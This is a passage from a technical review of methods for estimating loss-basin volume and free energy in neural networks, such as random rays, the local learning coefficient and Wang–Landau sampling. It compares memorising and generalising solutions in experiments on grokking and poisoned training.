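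An imperfect match still reduces the error a great deal. In the ellipsoid example, if P corrects for a ratio of 5 between the axes when the true ratio is 10, the error with 100 rays falls from about 750 nats to about 80. In the bell-curve example, halving the spread of the log-radii cuts the error to a quarter, which is still 1,250 nats. To reduce it to 1 nat, the radii would have to agree to within about 0.14%.

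Because overestimates are so unlikely, the preconditioner that gives the largest volume is the most accurate. Scherlis and Belrose compared several on a network with 4,810 parameters, trained on small images of digits. The full matrix of second derivatives gave almost no improvement. To their surprise, using only its diagonal worked much better. The running averages of squared gradients that Adam, a popular training algorithm, already stores for each parameter also worked much better, and they used these averages for larger networks.

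They do not know how much error remains. In the small network, the average over 3,000 rays was almost equal to the contribution of the single longest ray, both with and without preconditioning, as would be expected if longer rays were still missing. They suggest thermodynamic integration as a slower method that could provide a reference value.

### Regions that curve

Even with perfect averaging, the method measures only the part of the low-loss region that a straight line from the anchor can reach without leaving the region. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* gives an example with two weights, where the network's output is w₂w₁x. The loss depends only on the product w₁w₂, so the low-loss region is an endless valley along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. If the product may vary by 20% either way, the part reachable from the point (1, 1) has an area of 0.68 and extends only from w₁ = 0.30 to w₁ = 2.67. The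 section of the valley between w₁ = 0.01 and w₁ = 100 has an area of about 3.7.

The star domain's area is thus too small by a factor of about 5.4, or 1.7 nats. For a network with 1,000 independent pairs of this kind, the log volume would be too low by 1,700 nats. The visible area is the same from every point with w₁w₂ = 1. This is an advantage over curvature-based measures, which change when one weight grows and the other shrinks.

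Using the divergence does not solve this problem, because the outputs are identical all along the valley's centre line. A Gaussian prior reduces it by giving little weight to the valley's far ends. When two networks share an architecture, both have such valleys, so part of the omission cancels, but omissions from valleys that depend on the solution would not. In the grokking runs of Nanda and colleagues, the parameters moved for thousands of epochs while the training loss stayed flat. If that path bends, a star domain around the memorising network does not contain the part beyond the bend.

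Distances measured along straight lines can badly underestimate a basin's volume. In *Basins with Tentacles*, Zhang and Strogatz (2021) studied a ring of 83 oscillators, each of which pulls its two neighbours towards its own rhythm. The ring can settle into many different patterns. They moved away from each pattern along 1,000 random directions until the system no longer returned to it. The distances were all similar, as they would be for compact basins, but boxes of that size around all the patterns together filled at most 10⁻³⁴ of the space, whereas the basins fill all of it. Most of each basin lies in long tentacles, and a straight line leaves and re-enters the same basin repeatedly. Sampling the whole space shows that basin size follows a bell curve in the number of twists in the pattern, rather than the exponential fall that an earlier group had inferred from such local distances.

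Groisman (2026) proved in *The tentacles landscape* that a closely related ring of oscillators has the same kind of basin. With n oscillators, a typical ray first leaves the basin at a distance of about (π/2)√(n/ln n), while almost all of the basin's volume lies at about 1.81√n. For 83 oscillators, the first distance is roughly two-fifths of the second. These are basins of attraction, and a low-loss region in a neural network may have a different shape. But rays in the ring leave the basin at similar distances even though almost all of its volume lies farther out, so agreement between rays is poor evidence that a region is compact.

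### Networks that generalise well and badly

Ordinary training rarely produces a network that fits its training data but fails completely on new data, so Huang and colleagues made such networks by poisoning, which adds a term to the loss that rewards wrong answers on a separate set of examples. On photographs of house numbers, a normally trained network reached 97.1% test accuracy and a poisoned one 28.2%, both with perfect training accuracy. The basins around the good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude (23,000 nats) larger in volume than those around the bad ones. In a network with 270,000 parameters, the size of the one they trained on another image set, a basin would have this advantage if it were 9% wider in every direction.

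Scherlis and Belrose repeated the comparison using the divergence instead of the loss. They used ConvNeXt Atto, an image network with 3.4 million parameters, trained on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. The poisoned network again had the smaller volume at the end of training, with or without a preconditioner. This held even when they measured the divergence on training images, where the two networks behave alike. Earlier in training the poisoned network had the larger volume, until around 30,000 steps, when it began to do much worse on unseen images. The normal network's estimate without a preconditioner came almost entirely from one exceptionally long ray, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

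They also measured Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, at different points in its training and found that its volume shrank throughout. For the final model, they estimate that the probability of random parameters landing in the region is 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. This is about 27 nats per parameter, as if each one had to match to within a few parts in a trillion of its starting range, which is finer than the roughly seven digits that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic carries. The estimate may be this small partly because some trained weights lie far outside the starting range, but it could also be far below the true volume.

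Later tests by EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose worked, were less encouraging. The group trained small networks on modular addition and measured their volumes during training. Networks with ReLU and GELU activation functions had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks grokked. The final volumes did not correlate well with how the networks learned. EleutherAI also tried using local volume to detect deliberately misaligned models and anomalous inputs. Other methods did better at both, and the group said it had no current plans to continue this research.

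### The effect of more training data

A poisoned network is an imperfect substitute for one that memorises because, unlike a memorising network, it has to fit a set of wrong answers as well as its training data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* makes a more relevant comparison, between networks trained on small and large sets of correctly labelled data. It measures the volume around each network using only the loss on the small set. All the networks fit the small set, but those trained on more data generalise better.

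On MNIST, the networks with higher test accuracy had smaller basins, as measured by the loss on 60 images. Networks trained on 60 images reached a test accuracy of 67.5%, and those trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. Every random ray from the low-data networks went further than any ray from the full-data networks. Each volume estimate used 500 rays, and 50 rays gave the same trends.

Both results make sense if the volume depends on how many constraints a solution satisfies, because poisoning and more correct data both add constraints. A small basin is therefore not in itself a sign of poor generalisation. Wrong labels shrink the basin more than the same number of correct ones, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10, poisoned examples equal to about 3% of the training set were usually enough for a visible effect.

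Adding data also shrinks the basins, and those of the badly generalising networks shrink fastest because their loss rises on examples they have not seen. On MNIST, the longest radius around a network trained on D examples, measured with those same examples, falls roughly as D^(−0.18). Ten times as much data therefore shortens it by about a third, which lowers the log volume by nearly 100,000 nats in a network with about 235,000 parameters. The exponent changes to −0.26 when the loss cutoff is 0.01 instead of 0.1, so it depends on the choice of boundary as well as the network. The direction of the effect matches the ungrokking experiments of Varma and colleagues, where training favoured a memorising solution only when there was little data.

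The pattern is less clear for modular arithmetic. With enough data, training sometimes found basins smaller than those of networks trained on even more data, and the differences were about as large as the variation between random seeds. The paper suggests there may be many small basins of the same kind, whose total volume is large.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* also measured the volume during grokking. With about 33% of the modular arithmetic data, the training loss barely changed between 500 and 5,000 epochs, while test accuracy rose sharply and the volume fell steadily. The falling volume is hard to reconcile with Kozyrev's account, in which the network drifts towards a region of higher entropy. It does not rule that account out, because the whole generalising region could still be larger than the part measured from one network. The rays were also not uniformly random, because each parameter's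 share of a ray grew with the size of the weights in its layer or filter, and the paper's volume formula does not correct for this.

### Low-loss volume at each distance

Measuring each distance separately is one way to avoid the problems of both rare rays and line of sight. Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, average exp(−100L) over all parameter settings at a given distance from a trained network, where L is the loss plus a small penalty on the size of the weights. The logarithm of this average, divided by the number of parameters, is their local entropy. The average includes a setting even if the straight line back to the trained network crosses a region of high loss. With their 512 training examples, the factor of 100 corresponds to β ≈ 0.2, a temperature about five times that of the Bayesian posterior.

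Low-loss settings are rare on such a sphere, and uniformly random points would miss them. Bae and Jeong find them with adaptive sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of points, called particles, towards low loss in stages:

1. Scatter 512 particles over the sphere, with a bias towards smaller weights that accounts exactly for the penalty.
2. Turn on a little of the training loss, so that particles with lower loss gain weight relative to the others. Record the average factor by which the weights change. The program picks the largest step that keeps the weights reasonably even, which is why the method is called adaptive.
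3. If a few particles hold most of the weight, copy the heavy ones and drop the light ones.
4. Move each particle a short random distance along the sphere, and accept or reject the move so that the population keeps the right distribution.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss has its full strength, then multiply the recorded factors together.

This is annealed importance sampling with the copying step added. Bae and Jeong average the results of two independent populations. They checked the method on a perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights, for which statistical physics gives the local entropy in the limit of infinitely many weights. Their estimates approached this limiting value as they increased the number of weights from 40 to 320.

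They then trained networks of about 2,500 parameters on datasets that differed in how thoroughly the two labels were mixed among neighbouring examples. In the first group of datasets, the examples were points in a square, and the labels ranged from large single-label patches to a fine mixture. The more mixed the labels, the more sharply the local entropy fell close to the trained network, but further out it fell at nearly the same slow rate for every dataset.

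The same happened when they flipped a growing share of the labels on MNIST images, which forces a network to memorise. With the most label noise, the low-loss volume grew again over a range of intermediate distances. Pairs of digits that are hard to tell apart, such as 4 and 9, showed a milder effect than random labels. In all three experiments, the contraction of the low-loss volume at first steepened with distance more than the curvature at the trained network could explain, so a harmonic well fitted to that curvature would not capture this.

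Bae and Jeong compared solutions to different datasets, whereas here we want to compare two solutions to the same data. Their method could be adapted by adding up the spheres around each solution, but a large enough sphere around a memorising network would also pass through generalising ones, so the sum would need an outer limit or a test of accuracy. The estimates would also need to be precise, because in a network with 2,500 parameters an error of 0.01 in the local entropy is an error of 25 nats. The method also takes much more computation than using rays. The experiment with points in a square needed 2.7 million separate estimates, covering 250 distances for each of ten trained networks on each of 1,080 datasets, and was practical only because the networks were so small.

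## Ranking memorising and generalising basins by the local learning coefficient

Random rays and sphere sampling are both ways to estimate how much low-loss volume surrounds a trained network. The local learning coefficient measures how fast that volume shrinks as the loss cutoff tightens. This rate is easier to estimate than the volume itself, and a single sampling run near the trained parameters can be enough. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings make the same predictions. Several researchers have proposed that generalising solutions have lower coefficients than memorising ones, and therefore lower free energies.

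### Volume scaling

Take a minimum w* of the loss and a neighbourhood U in which no point has a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume, weighted by the prior, of the points in U whose loss is at most ε above L(w*). For very small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−ln ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient and c is a constant. The whole number m, called the multiplicity, is often 1, in which case V(ε) ≈ cε^λ.

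At an ordinary minimum, the loss rises quadratically in all d directions. The low-loss region is an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε, so λ = d/2. Flat directions lower the coefficient. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) compares two loss functions of two weights. The coefficient is 1 for w₁² + w₂², so reducing the cutoff by a factor of 100 reduces the low-loss area by the same factor. It is 1/4 for w₁²w₂⁴, so the same change in cutoff reduces the area by a factor of only about 3.2. A direction along which the loss never changes adds nothing to λ, so 2λ is roughly the number of directions that the loss constrains.

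### From volume to free energy

Suppose that β = 1 and m = 1. The partition function of U adds up the volume at each excess loss ε, weighted by exp(−nε):

Z(U) = exp(−nL(w*)) ∫ exp(−nε) dV(ε) ≈ exp(−nL(w*)) · c Γ(λ + 1) n^(−λ),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The free energy is therefore

F(U) ≈ nL(w*) + λ ln n − ln[c Γ(λ + 1)].

The last term does not grow with n, so for large n people usually drop it and write F = nL + λ ln n. The full expansion in Furman and Lau also contains −(m − 1) ln ln n and a random term, which depends on the particular training examples and does not grow with n either. If two solutions have the same training loss, their free energies differ by about (λ_A − λ_B) ln n. The solution with the smaller λ is more probable once n is large enough.

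Watanabe's theorem is about the population loss, the average loss over all the data that could be drawn. A memorising solution is not normally a minimum of that loss. It makes errors on new examples, so nL grows in proportion to n, much faster than λ ln n. Comparing it with a generalising solution makes more sense for a fixed training set that both fit. In that case λ describes the training loss, and the same integral gives F ≈ nβL + λ ln(nβ) as the temperature falls. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* takes this fixed-data view and does not treat training time as a growing number of examples.

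### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

If V(ε) = cε^λ, the average of nβ(L(w) − L(w*)) over the sampled parameters is exactly λ. In a quadratic basin each direction contributes ½, just as each vibration of a classical solid stores the same average potential energy at a given temperature. Furman and Lau note that λ corresponds to a heat capacity, which chemists estimate by sampling in much the same way. They describe the standard procedure, which Lau and other colleagues introduced in 2023:

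1. Start at the trained parameters w* and record the loss there.
2. Attach a spring with energy (γ/2)|w − w*|², which pulls the sampler back towards w*.
3. Choose the temperature, usually β = 1/ln n.
4. Take many steps of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics: new w = w − α[nβ g(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √(2α) ξ. The step size α and the noise ξ are as before, but g(w) is the gradient of the mean loss on a small random batch of examples instead of the whole training set.
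5. Discard the early steps, during which the loss is still rising, and average the loss over the rest. The estimate is nβ(⟨L⟩ − L(w*)).

Using batches makes large datasets feasible to use, but each batch adds noise on top of the intended noise ξ. The batch noise is proportional to α and the intended noise to √α, so the batch noise matters less as the steps get smaller. At practical step sizes, it can still raise the sampler's effective temperature and bias the estimate. Exact samplers remove such errors by rejecting some proposed steps, but this one accepts every step, so its estimate is not guaranteed to be unbiased.

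In this method the spring, rather than a fixed line, marks the edge of the basin. It also affects the answer. For a quadratic direction with curvature h, a short calculation gives a contribution of

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

instead of ½. Directions with curvature well above γ/(nβ) count almost fully, and those well below it hardly count at all. In practice the estimate is therefore a soft count of the stiff directions.

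### Thermodynamic integration at one temperature

When thermodynamic integration runs from the prior to the posterior, its formula becomes

F = ∫ ⟨nL⟩_t dt, from t = 0 to t = 1,

where t multiplies the loss. By the mean value theorem, this integral equals ⟨nL⟩ at some particular value t*. Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2016), in *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, point out that a single run at t* would therefore be enough. Finding t* is generally intractable, but Watanabe proved that it approaches 1/ln n as n grows. The usual temperature in the procedure above comes from this result. With β = 1/ln n, the average of nL is about nL(w*) + λ ln n, which is the free energy without its constant term.

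The missing constant can matter even with one parameter. Friel and colleagues tested the approximation on estimating the mean of a normal distribution with known variance. With 50 observations averaging 0 and a prior for the mean centred on 0 with variance 10, their formulas give a free energy 1.2 nats higher than the single-temperature estimate. If the prior variance is 1,000, the error is 3.5 nats. The coefficient is ½ in both cases. The width of the prior affects only the constant, which the estimate at 1/ln n barely reflects. Two basins of one network share a prior, so some of this error would cancel when they are compared.

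### Tests against known coefficients

Exact coefficients are known for very few networks. The main test case is the deep linear network, a chain of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. It can compute only linear functions, but its parameter space has many flat directions, and Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for its coefficient. Furman and Lau generated random deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and their estimates agreed well with the formula. The comparison was slightly inexact because the formula gives the lowest coefficient among all perfect solutions, whereas they estimated the coefficient at a randomly chosen one.

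They also tested the effect of using batches on a small nonlinear network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. For training sets of 100 to 100,000 examples, the batch estimates agreed closely with those of an exact sampler that used all the data at every step, and the batch version was much faster on the larger sets. The step size needed the most care. If it is too small, the sampler does not spread out before the run ends and the estimate is too low. Even a slow upward drift in the loss at the end of a run can mean a serious underestimate. If the step size is too large, the sampler becomes unstable and the estimate is usually too high.

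*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) made the test stricter by constructing solutions whose coefficient at that exact point is known. Some of these solutions were typical, and others were as degenerate as possible, meaning they had the lowest coefficient of any perfect solution. The paper compared five samplers in runs of 50,000 steps, discarding the first 90% of each run.

Plain stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated the local learning coefficient at the most degenerate ones. Two samplers that adapt each parameter's step size, using methods from the training algorithms RMSProp and Adam, overestimated it at typical solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates. Both errors would tend to widen the estimated gap between a typical solution and a very degenerate one, so they seem more likely to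 exaggerate a real difference than to reverse it.

In the larger networks, the two adaptive samplers ranked pairs of solutions correctly over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers did. With the plain sampler, the average error came close to zero only at step sizes where many runs diverged. These tests covered only the most degenerate solutions, because computing the exact coefficient of a typical solution becomes infeasible beyond about 10,000 parameters.

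There is also no proof that these samplers work on deep linear networks. The usual convergence proofs require the gradient to grow no faster than the distance from the starting point, or something similar. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so any network with more than one layer violates this condition. Deep linear networks are less varied than real ones, so good results on them may not carry over.

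### How precise the estimates must be

Suppose a memorising solution has a coefficient of 550, a generalising one has 500, and both fit the same 2,000 examples equally well. Since ln 2,000 is about 7.6, the free energies differ by 50 × 7.6 = 380 nats in favour of the generalising solution. This is an enormous difference in probability, but a 10% error in either coefficient would change the free energy gap by about as much. If the true gap were 24 nats, as in the first worked example, the coefficients would differ by about 3.2, or 0.6%.

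More data helps only slowly, because doubling the number of examples adds 35 nats to the gap if the coefficients stay the same, and a given error in a coefficient then also produces a larger error in nats. The method works best for solutions whose coefficients differ by much more than the sampler's error.

### A formula for quadratic networks

Ben Cullen and colleagues, in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derive local learning coefficients for a network that adds two numbers modulo p. The input has d = 2p entries in two blocks, and a single 1 in each block marks one of the numbers. Each of K hidden neurons computes a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it. The p outputs are weighted sums of these squares, and training minimises the squared error.

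The derivation counts the independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter the network's function. Each neuron has d input weights and p output weights. Because of the squaring, doubling a neuron's input weights and quartering its output weights has no effect, so each neuron contributes d + p − 1 directions rather than d + p. For the whole network,

λ = K(d + p − 1)/2.

This holds under several conditions. Each neuron must have at least one nonzero input weight and one nonzero output weight. The neurons must be in general position, meaning that no special algebraic relation holds between them, and their contributions must not overlap. The total K(d + p − 1) must be smaller than pd(d + 1)/2, the dimension of the space of quadratic functions with p outputs. The loss must also rise quadratically whenever the function changes.

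With p = 7, d = 14 and K = 10, the formula gives λ = 10 × 20/2 = 100. The size condition holds easily, since 200 is less than 735. The network has 210 parameters, so an ordinary minimum would have a coefficient of 105. A solution in general position is therefore almost as constrained as an ordinary minimum.

For modular addition, even 100 is slightly too high. Each neuron's input is the sum of one weight from the first block and one from the second. Adding a constant to all its first-block weights and subtracting it from all its second-block weights leaves the result unchanged for every valid input, so the loss stays the same even though the function changes on invalid inputs. Each neuron therefore has one more flat direction than the formula allows for, which lowers the coefficient to at most 95.

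### The predicted order of the two basins

For the memorising basin, Cullen and colleagues assume that the hidden weights stay frozen at their random starting values and only the output weights fit the data. If K is larger than 2p − 1 and much smaller than p², they find λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. The upper value is probably correct, because random neurons of this kind almost always give linearly independent features when K is below p². For the generalising basin, in which the hidden weights have learned useful features, they put d = 2p into the general formula and get K(3p − 1)/2.

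Cullen and colleagues conclude that grokking takes a network from a higher coefficient to a lower one. Their own formulas give the opposite order, because K(3p − 1)/2 is nearly three times pK/2. Their main experiment used p = 53 and K = 1,024:

| | Predicted coefficient |
|---|---|
| Memorising, lower bound | 2,783 |
| Memorising, upper bound | 27,136 |
| Generalising, all 1,024 neurons distinct | 80,896 |
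| Generalising, 343 distinct neurons | 27,097 |

A trained network may have fewer distinct neurons than its width suggests, in which case the smaller number replaces K. The generalising solution falls below the memorising upper bound only if it has at most 343 distinct neurons, about a third of the total, and below the lower bound only if it has at most 35.

The two predictions are also not directly comparable, because the memorising one treats the hidden weights as fixed, and freeing them can only raise the coefficient or leave it unchanged. The training set also limits the coefficient. Its roughly 1,120 pairs, with 53 outputs each, give about 59,500 numbers to fit, so the coefficient of the training loss cannot exceed about 29,800 at a typical perfect fit. A sampler using the training data therefore cannot be measuring the value of 80,896. The formulas do not determine which basin has the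 lower coefficient.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, do get the expected order in a simplified model with p² possible weights. The memorising solution uses nearly all of these weights, and the generalising one uses only p. Taking half the number of nonzero weights as a stand-in for the coefficient gives p²/2 and p/2, or about 4,700 and 49 for p = 97. But the model includes an explicit penalty on nonzero weights, so the fact that it favours the solution with fewer of them isn't evidence that ordinary networks do.

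### Coefficients measured during grokking

Cullen and colleagues also estimated the coefficient throughout training, using only the training data. They trained on 40% of the pairs for p = 53 and averaged over 100 random seeds. After the networks had fitted the training examples, the estimated coefficient rose to a peak and then declined, while validation accuracy climbed sharply. The pattern was similar for other values of p, network width, learning rate and weight decay.

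This is the paper's best evidence for a link between the coefficient and generalisation, and it does not depend on the formulas. However, it is unclear how much of the change is in λ itself. The sampler used nβ = 30 and γ = 5, so directions with curvature well below about 0.17 barely affect the estimate. Each estimate came from three chains of 700 steps, with the first 100 discarded. At the step size used, the spring alone takes about 4,000 steps to equilibrate a flat direction, so the estimates probably reflect how much the loss rises during a short random walk away from the network. The method also assumes that w* is a minimum, and a network that is still changing may not be at one. If the sampler finds points with lower loss than w*, the estimate will be too low and can be negative.

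The trace of the Hessian, a simpler measure that sums the curvatures in all directions, also peaked before the networks generalised and then fell. If most curvatures are well below γ/(nβ), the soft count is proportional to the trace, which may be why the trace and the estimated coefficient behaved similarly for much of the training. After validation accuracy levelled off, the estimated coefficient kept falling until it reached a plateau, but the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was removing constrained directions while the remaining ones became steeper.

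Cullen and colleagues also tested how the formula depends on size. The final estimates rose linearly with p and with K, even though networks of every width generalised. They take this to suggest that wider networks are more than a small solution with spare neurons added, which would make it harder to explain the order of the basins by a small number of distinct neurons. But pK/2, the upper bound for memorising networks, is also linear in both p and K, so the test does not distinguish between the two predictions. The absolute values cannot distinguish between them either, because changing the spring strength and the step size shifted the estimate for the same network by orders of magnitude. The researchers therefore kept these settings fixed and relied only on relative changes.

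Larger learning rates lowered the coefficient's peak and shortened the delay before generalisation. Cullen and colleagues suggest that large steps steer training away from basins with high coefficients. They present this as an interpretation because the theory describes the posterior, not the path of training.

### Polynomials with estimates that are too low

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tried the estimator on a much simpler model. He took 500 samples, with inputs from −1 to 1 or from a narrower interval, and fitted polynomials of degree up to about 1,000. Different coefficients always give different polynomials, so λ should be half the number of coefficients. The estimates were lower than this on every interval, and lowest on the narrowest.

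Lakkapragada's explanation is that different polynomials can become the same function when the inputs are restricted to an interval, which is impossible. Two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points, and an interval contains infinitely many. Restricting the inputs therefore creates no truly flat directions in the population loss.

Two other effects could produce the low estimates. The first comes from using only 500 samples. Different polynomials of degree 500 or more can agree at every sample, so the training loss constrains at most 500 directions. At degree 1,000, the local learning coefficient of the training loss is therefore at most 250 instead of about 500.

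The second effect also applies at low degrees. On the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, the average of x²⁰ is about 0.000000045, so changing the coefficient of x¹⁰ has almost no effect on the squared error. With β = 1/ln n and Lakkapragada's spring strength, γ = 1, this direction alone would contribute about 0.000004 to the estimate instead of ½. Raising its contribution to even ¼ would take around 200 million samples. High powers of x are smaller still on a narrower interval, which fits the pattern he found.

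The true coefficient λ describes the limit where the excess loss goes to zero, and a network trained on a few thousand examples may be far from that limit. The soft count can then be more relevant than λ to the actual free energy, but it depends on the temperature and the spring. Multiplying it by ln n is also unsafe, because the number of directions that contribute would change with n.

### A memorising network with a lower coefficient

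In a footnote, Lakkapragada also compares two models on data from a sine wave, without giving numbers. One was a wide nonlinear network that memorised the data, and the other was a linear model built from sine and cosine waves, which generalised. The memorising network had the lower estimated coefficient, which he attributes to its many flat directions.

Since the two models had different architectures, this does not contradict the idea that generalising solutions have lower coefficients within one network. But it does show that a low coefficient is not in itself a sign of generalisation. Furman and Lau make the same point with a model that has a single parameter w between 0 and 1 and computes

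f(x) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x),

where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the data come from f₁, the solution is w = 1 and λ is ½. If they come from f₂, the solution is w = 0 and λ is only 1/16, because w⁸ barely changes near zero. For this model the lookup table is the less complex of the two. Furman and Lau think that neural networks may favour simple functions more consistently than such an artificial model, but they leave this as an open question.

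The argument linking λ to generalisation relies largely on another of Watanabe's theorems. If the model can represent the true rule, Bayesian predictions have an expected error of about λ/n, measured as a divergence from the true distribution. These predictions average over the whole posterior, and λ here is the coefficient for parameters that reproduce the true rule. A memorising solution does not reproduce that rule, so its coefficient does not give its error on new examples.

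### Constant terms and barriers

Ranking by λ also leaves out the basin's widths along the constrained directions, which affect only the constant c. In the example with coefficients of 550 and 500, the loss constrains about 1,100 directions in the memorising basin. If the basin were 41% wider along each of them, its free energy would fall by 380 nats, cancelling the generalising basin's advantage with no change in either coefficient. Measuring c requires thermodynamic integration over a range of temperatures or some other estimate of the volume.

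The constant c may help explain an apparent conflict with the random-ray measurements in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. The low-loss volume fell there as the network grokked, whereas a falling coefficient λ suggests that it should grow. At a fixed loss cutoff, however, a smaller c can outweigh a smaller λ. This is probably not the full explanation, because Cullen and colleagues found that the total curvature fell during the transition too. The two experiments also used different networks, and the random rays stretched further along large weights.

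The expansion has no term for barriers. The coefficient describes the surroundings of one solution, so two solutions with coefficients of 550 and 500 could lie in a single connected valley or on opposite sides of a high ridge. The coefficient could decline during training in either case. Lakkapragada nevertheless used estimated changes in free energy to predict how long networks take to grok, a test that depends on whether the free energy difference between two basins is related to the barrier between them.

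## Wang–Landau sampling of training loss and test accuracy

Wang–Landau sampling, a method from statistical physics, estimates the volume of parameter space at each value or pair of values of one or two quantities the researcher chooses, such as the training loss L and the test accuracy Q. For these two quantities, the volume is the density of states, g(L, Q), and its logarithm is the entropy. The method covers the whole parameter space, whereas random rays, thermodynamic integration and the local learning coefficient measure the surroundings of one trained network and miss solutions of the same kind elsewhere.

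The density of states gives the free energy at any temperature. With a uniform prior,

F(Q) = −ln Σ g(L, Q) exp(−nβL), with the sum running over all values of L.

Test accuracy is the collective variable Q here. If memorising and generalising solutions were two metastable states, and test accuracy separated them well, the free energy F(Q) would have a dip at low accuracy, another at high accuracy and a hump between them. A single calculation would then give both the free energy difference and the barrier.

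### Building the estimate during the walk

Even a small network has too many weight settings to count one by one. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) point out in *Density of states in neural networks* that 100 weights that can each be +1 or −1 have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ settings, and checking one per nanosecond would take more than 10¹³ years. Drawing settings at random is little better, because it finds only the most common loss values.

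Wang and Landau (2001), in *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm*, start from a simple observation. If a random walk visits each setting with probability proportional to 1/g, it spends equal time at every energy, however rare that energy is. The density g is the unknown, so their algorithm estimates it during the walk. For a network with binary weights, where the energy E is the number of training errors, the steps are:

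1. Set g(E) = 1 and the visit count H(E) = 0 for every E. Set the update factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Propose a new setting by flipping a few weights. Call its energy E′.
3. Accept the proposal with probability min(1, g(E)/g(E′)). Otherwise stay put.
4. Multiply g at the current energy by f, and add 1 to H there.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the histogram H is flat, which usually means that no energy has had less than 80% of the average number of visits.
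6. Replace f by its square root, reset H to zero and return to step 2. Stop when f is very close to 1.

Suppose a network has ten weights, each +1 or −1, and E counts how many are −1. There are 252 settings with E = 5, 210 with E = 4 and only one with E = 0. Once the estimate is right, the walk always accepts a step from E = 5 to E = 4, but accepts a step from E = 4 to E = 5 with probability 210/252, or about 0.83. These rejections offset the larger number of settings near the middle, so the walk spends as much time at E = 0 as at E = 5.

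The large initial factor pushes the walk away from energies it has already visited. With too small a factor, the walk would take an extremely long time to reach all the energies, according to *Determining the density of states for classical statistical models*. The drawback of a large factor is that the acceptance rule keeps changing, so at first the walk does not sample any fixed distribution. The remaining error in ln g is roughly proportional to ln f. Wang and Landau stopped when ln f fell below 10⁻⁸, which takes 27 halvings.

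Halving ln f can shrink the updates too quickly. If all the remaining updates add up to less than the remaining error, the walk can't correct it, however long it runs. *Fast algorithm to calculate density of states* (Belardinelli and Pereyra, 2007) instead makes ln f fall in proportion to 1/t at long times t. The sum of these updates grows without limit, so the walk can still correct old errors.

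The algorithm determines g only up to a constant factor, which does not affect free energy differences. In a binary network with N weights, the values of g must add up to 2^N, which fixes the constant if the walk covers every energy.

Wang and Landau found an average error of 0.035% in ln g on a 32 × 32 lattice of magnets for which the exact answer is known. They also tested a larger lattice model with an ordered phase and a disordered one. At the temperature where the two phases are equally probable, the energies between them are about a billion times less probable, a barrier of 21 nats. An ordinary sampler would almost never cross this barrier, but a walk that spends equal time at every energy crosses it routinely. If a similar barrier separates memorising and generalising solutions, the method could be very useful.

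The histogram shows only whether the walk has covered the chosen quantities. A walk can visit every energy equally often and still miss a family of parameter settings with the same energies, if they lie behind a barrier in a direction that the chosen quantities don't track.

### Overlapping windows and swaps

One way to speed up the calculation is to split the energy range into windows and run a separate walk in each. This makes missed regions more likely, because two groups of settings in the same window may be connected only by a path that leaves it. Vogel, Li and colleagues (2013), in *A generic, hierarchical framework for massively parallel Wang-Landau sampling*, let walkers in overlapping windows swap settings, a technique called replica exchange. Suppose walker i holds setting X, walker j holds setting Y, and both energies lie in the overlap. The walkers swap with probability

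min[1, gᵢ(E(X)) gⱼ(E(Y)) / (gᵢ(E(Y)) gⱼ(E(X)))],

where gᵢ and gⱼ are their current estimates. A setting that is stuck in one window can then travel to another, change there and return by a different route. Vogel and colleagues found that an overlap of about 75% worked well. One of their examples was a model of lipid molecules whose density of states spans more than 1,600 orders of magnitude, or about 3,700 nats.

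Swaps don't guarantee that the walkers reach every region. Independent runs from different starting points are still a useful check, although they can all miss the same region.

### Moving all the parameters at once

Flipping a few weights at a time suits a binary network. With a million continuous parameters, changing a few at a time is slow, and a random change to all of them has to be tiny or it will almost always raise the loss. Molecular dynamics avoids this by giving every parameter a velocity and using gradients to steer the motion. In the Wang–Landau version, the force comes from the running estimate S(L, Q) = ln g(L, Q):

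force on w = −(∂S/∂L) ∇L − (∂S/∂Q) ∇Q.

This force pushes the network towards combinations of loss and accuracy with low estimated entropy. It balances the drift towards high entropy, so loss and accuracy can both vary freely. *Wang-Landau molecular dynamics technique to search for low-energy conformational space of proteins* (2007) uses energy alone and multiplies the ordinary force on each atom by a factor that depends on the energy.

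A histogram estimate of S gives noisy derivatives, because the counts in neighbouring bins are noisy. Junghans, Perez and Vogel (2014), in *Molecular Dynamics in the Multicanonical Ensemble*, replace the single-bin update with a small Gaussian hill that also raises the estimate nearby. In a simulation of 500 silver atoms, the widest hills they tried cut the average time to a first flat histogram from 81 to 26 nanoseconds, though both figures had uncertainties of more than 20 nanoseconds. They also showed that, with suitable settings, the method is identical to metadynamics, a popular method in chemistry that adds repulsive hills wherever the system has already been.

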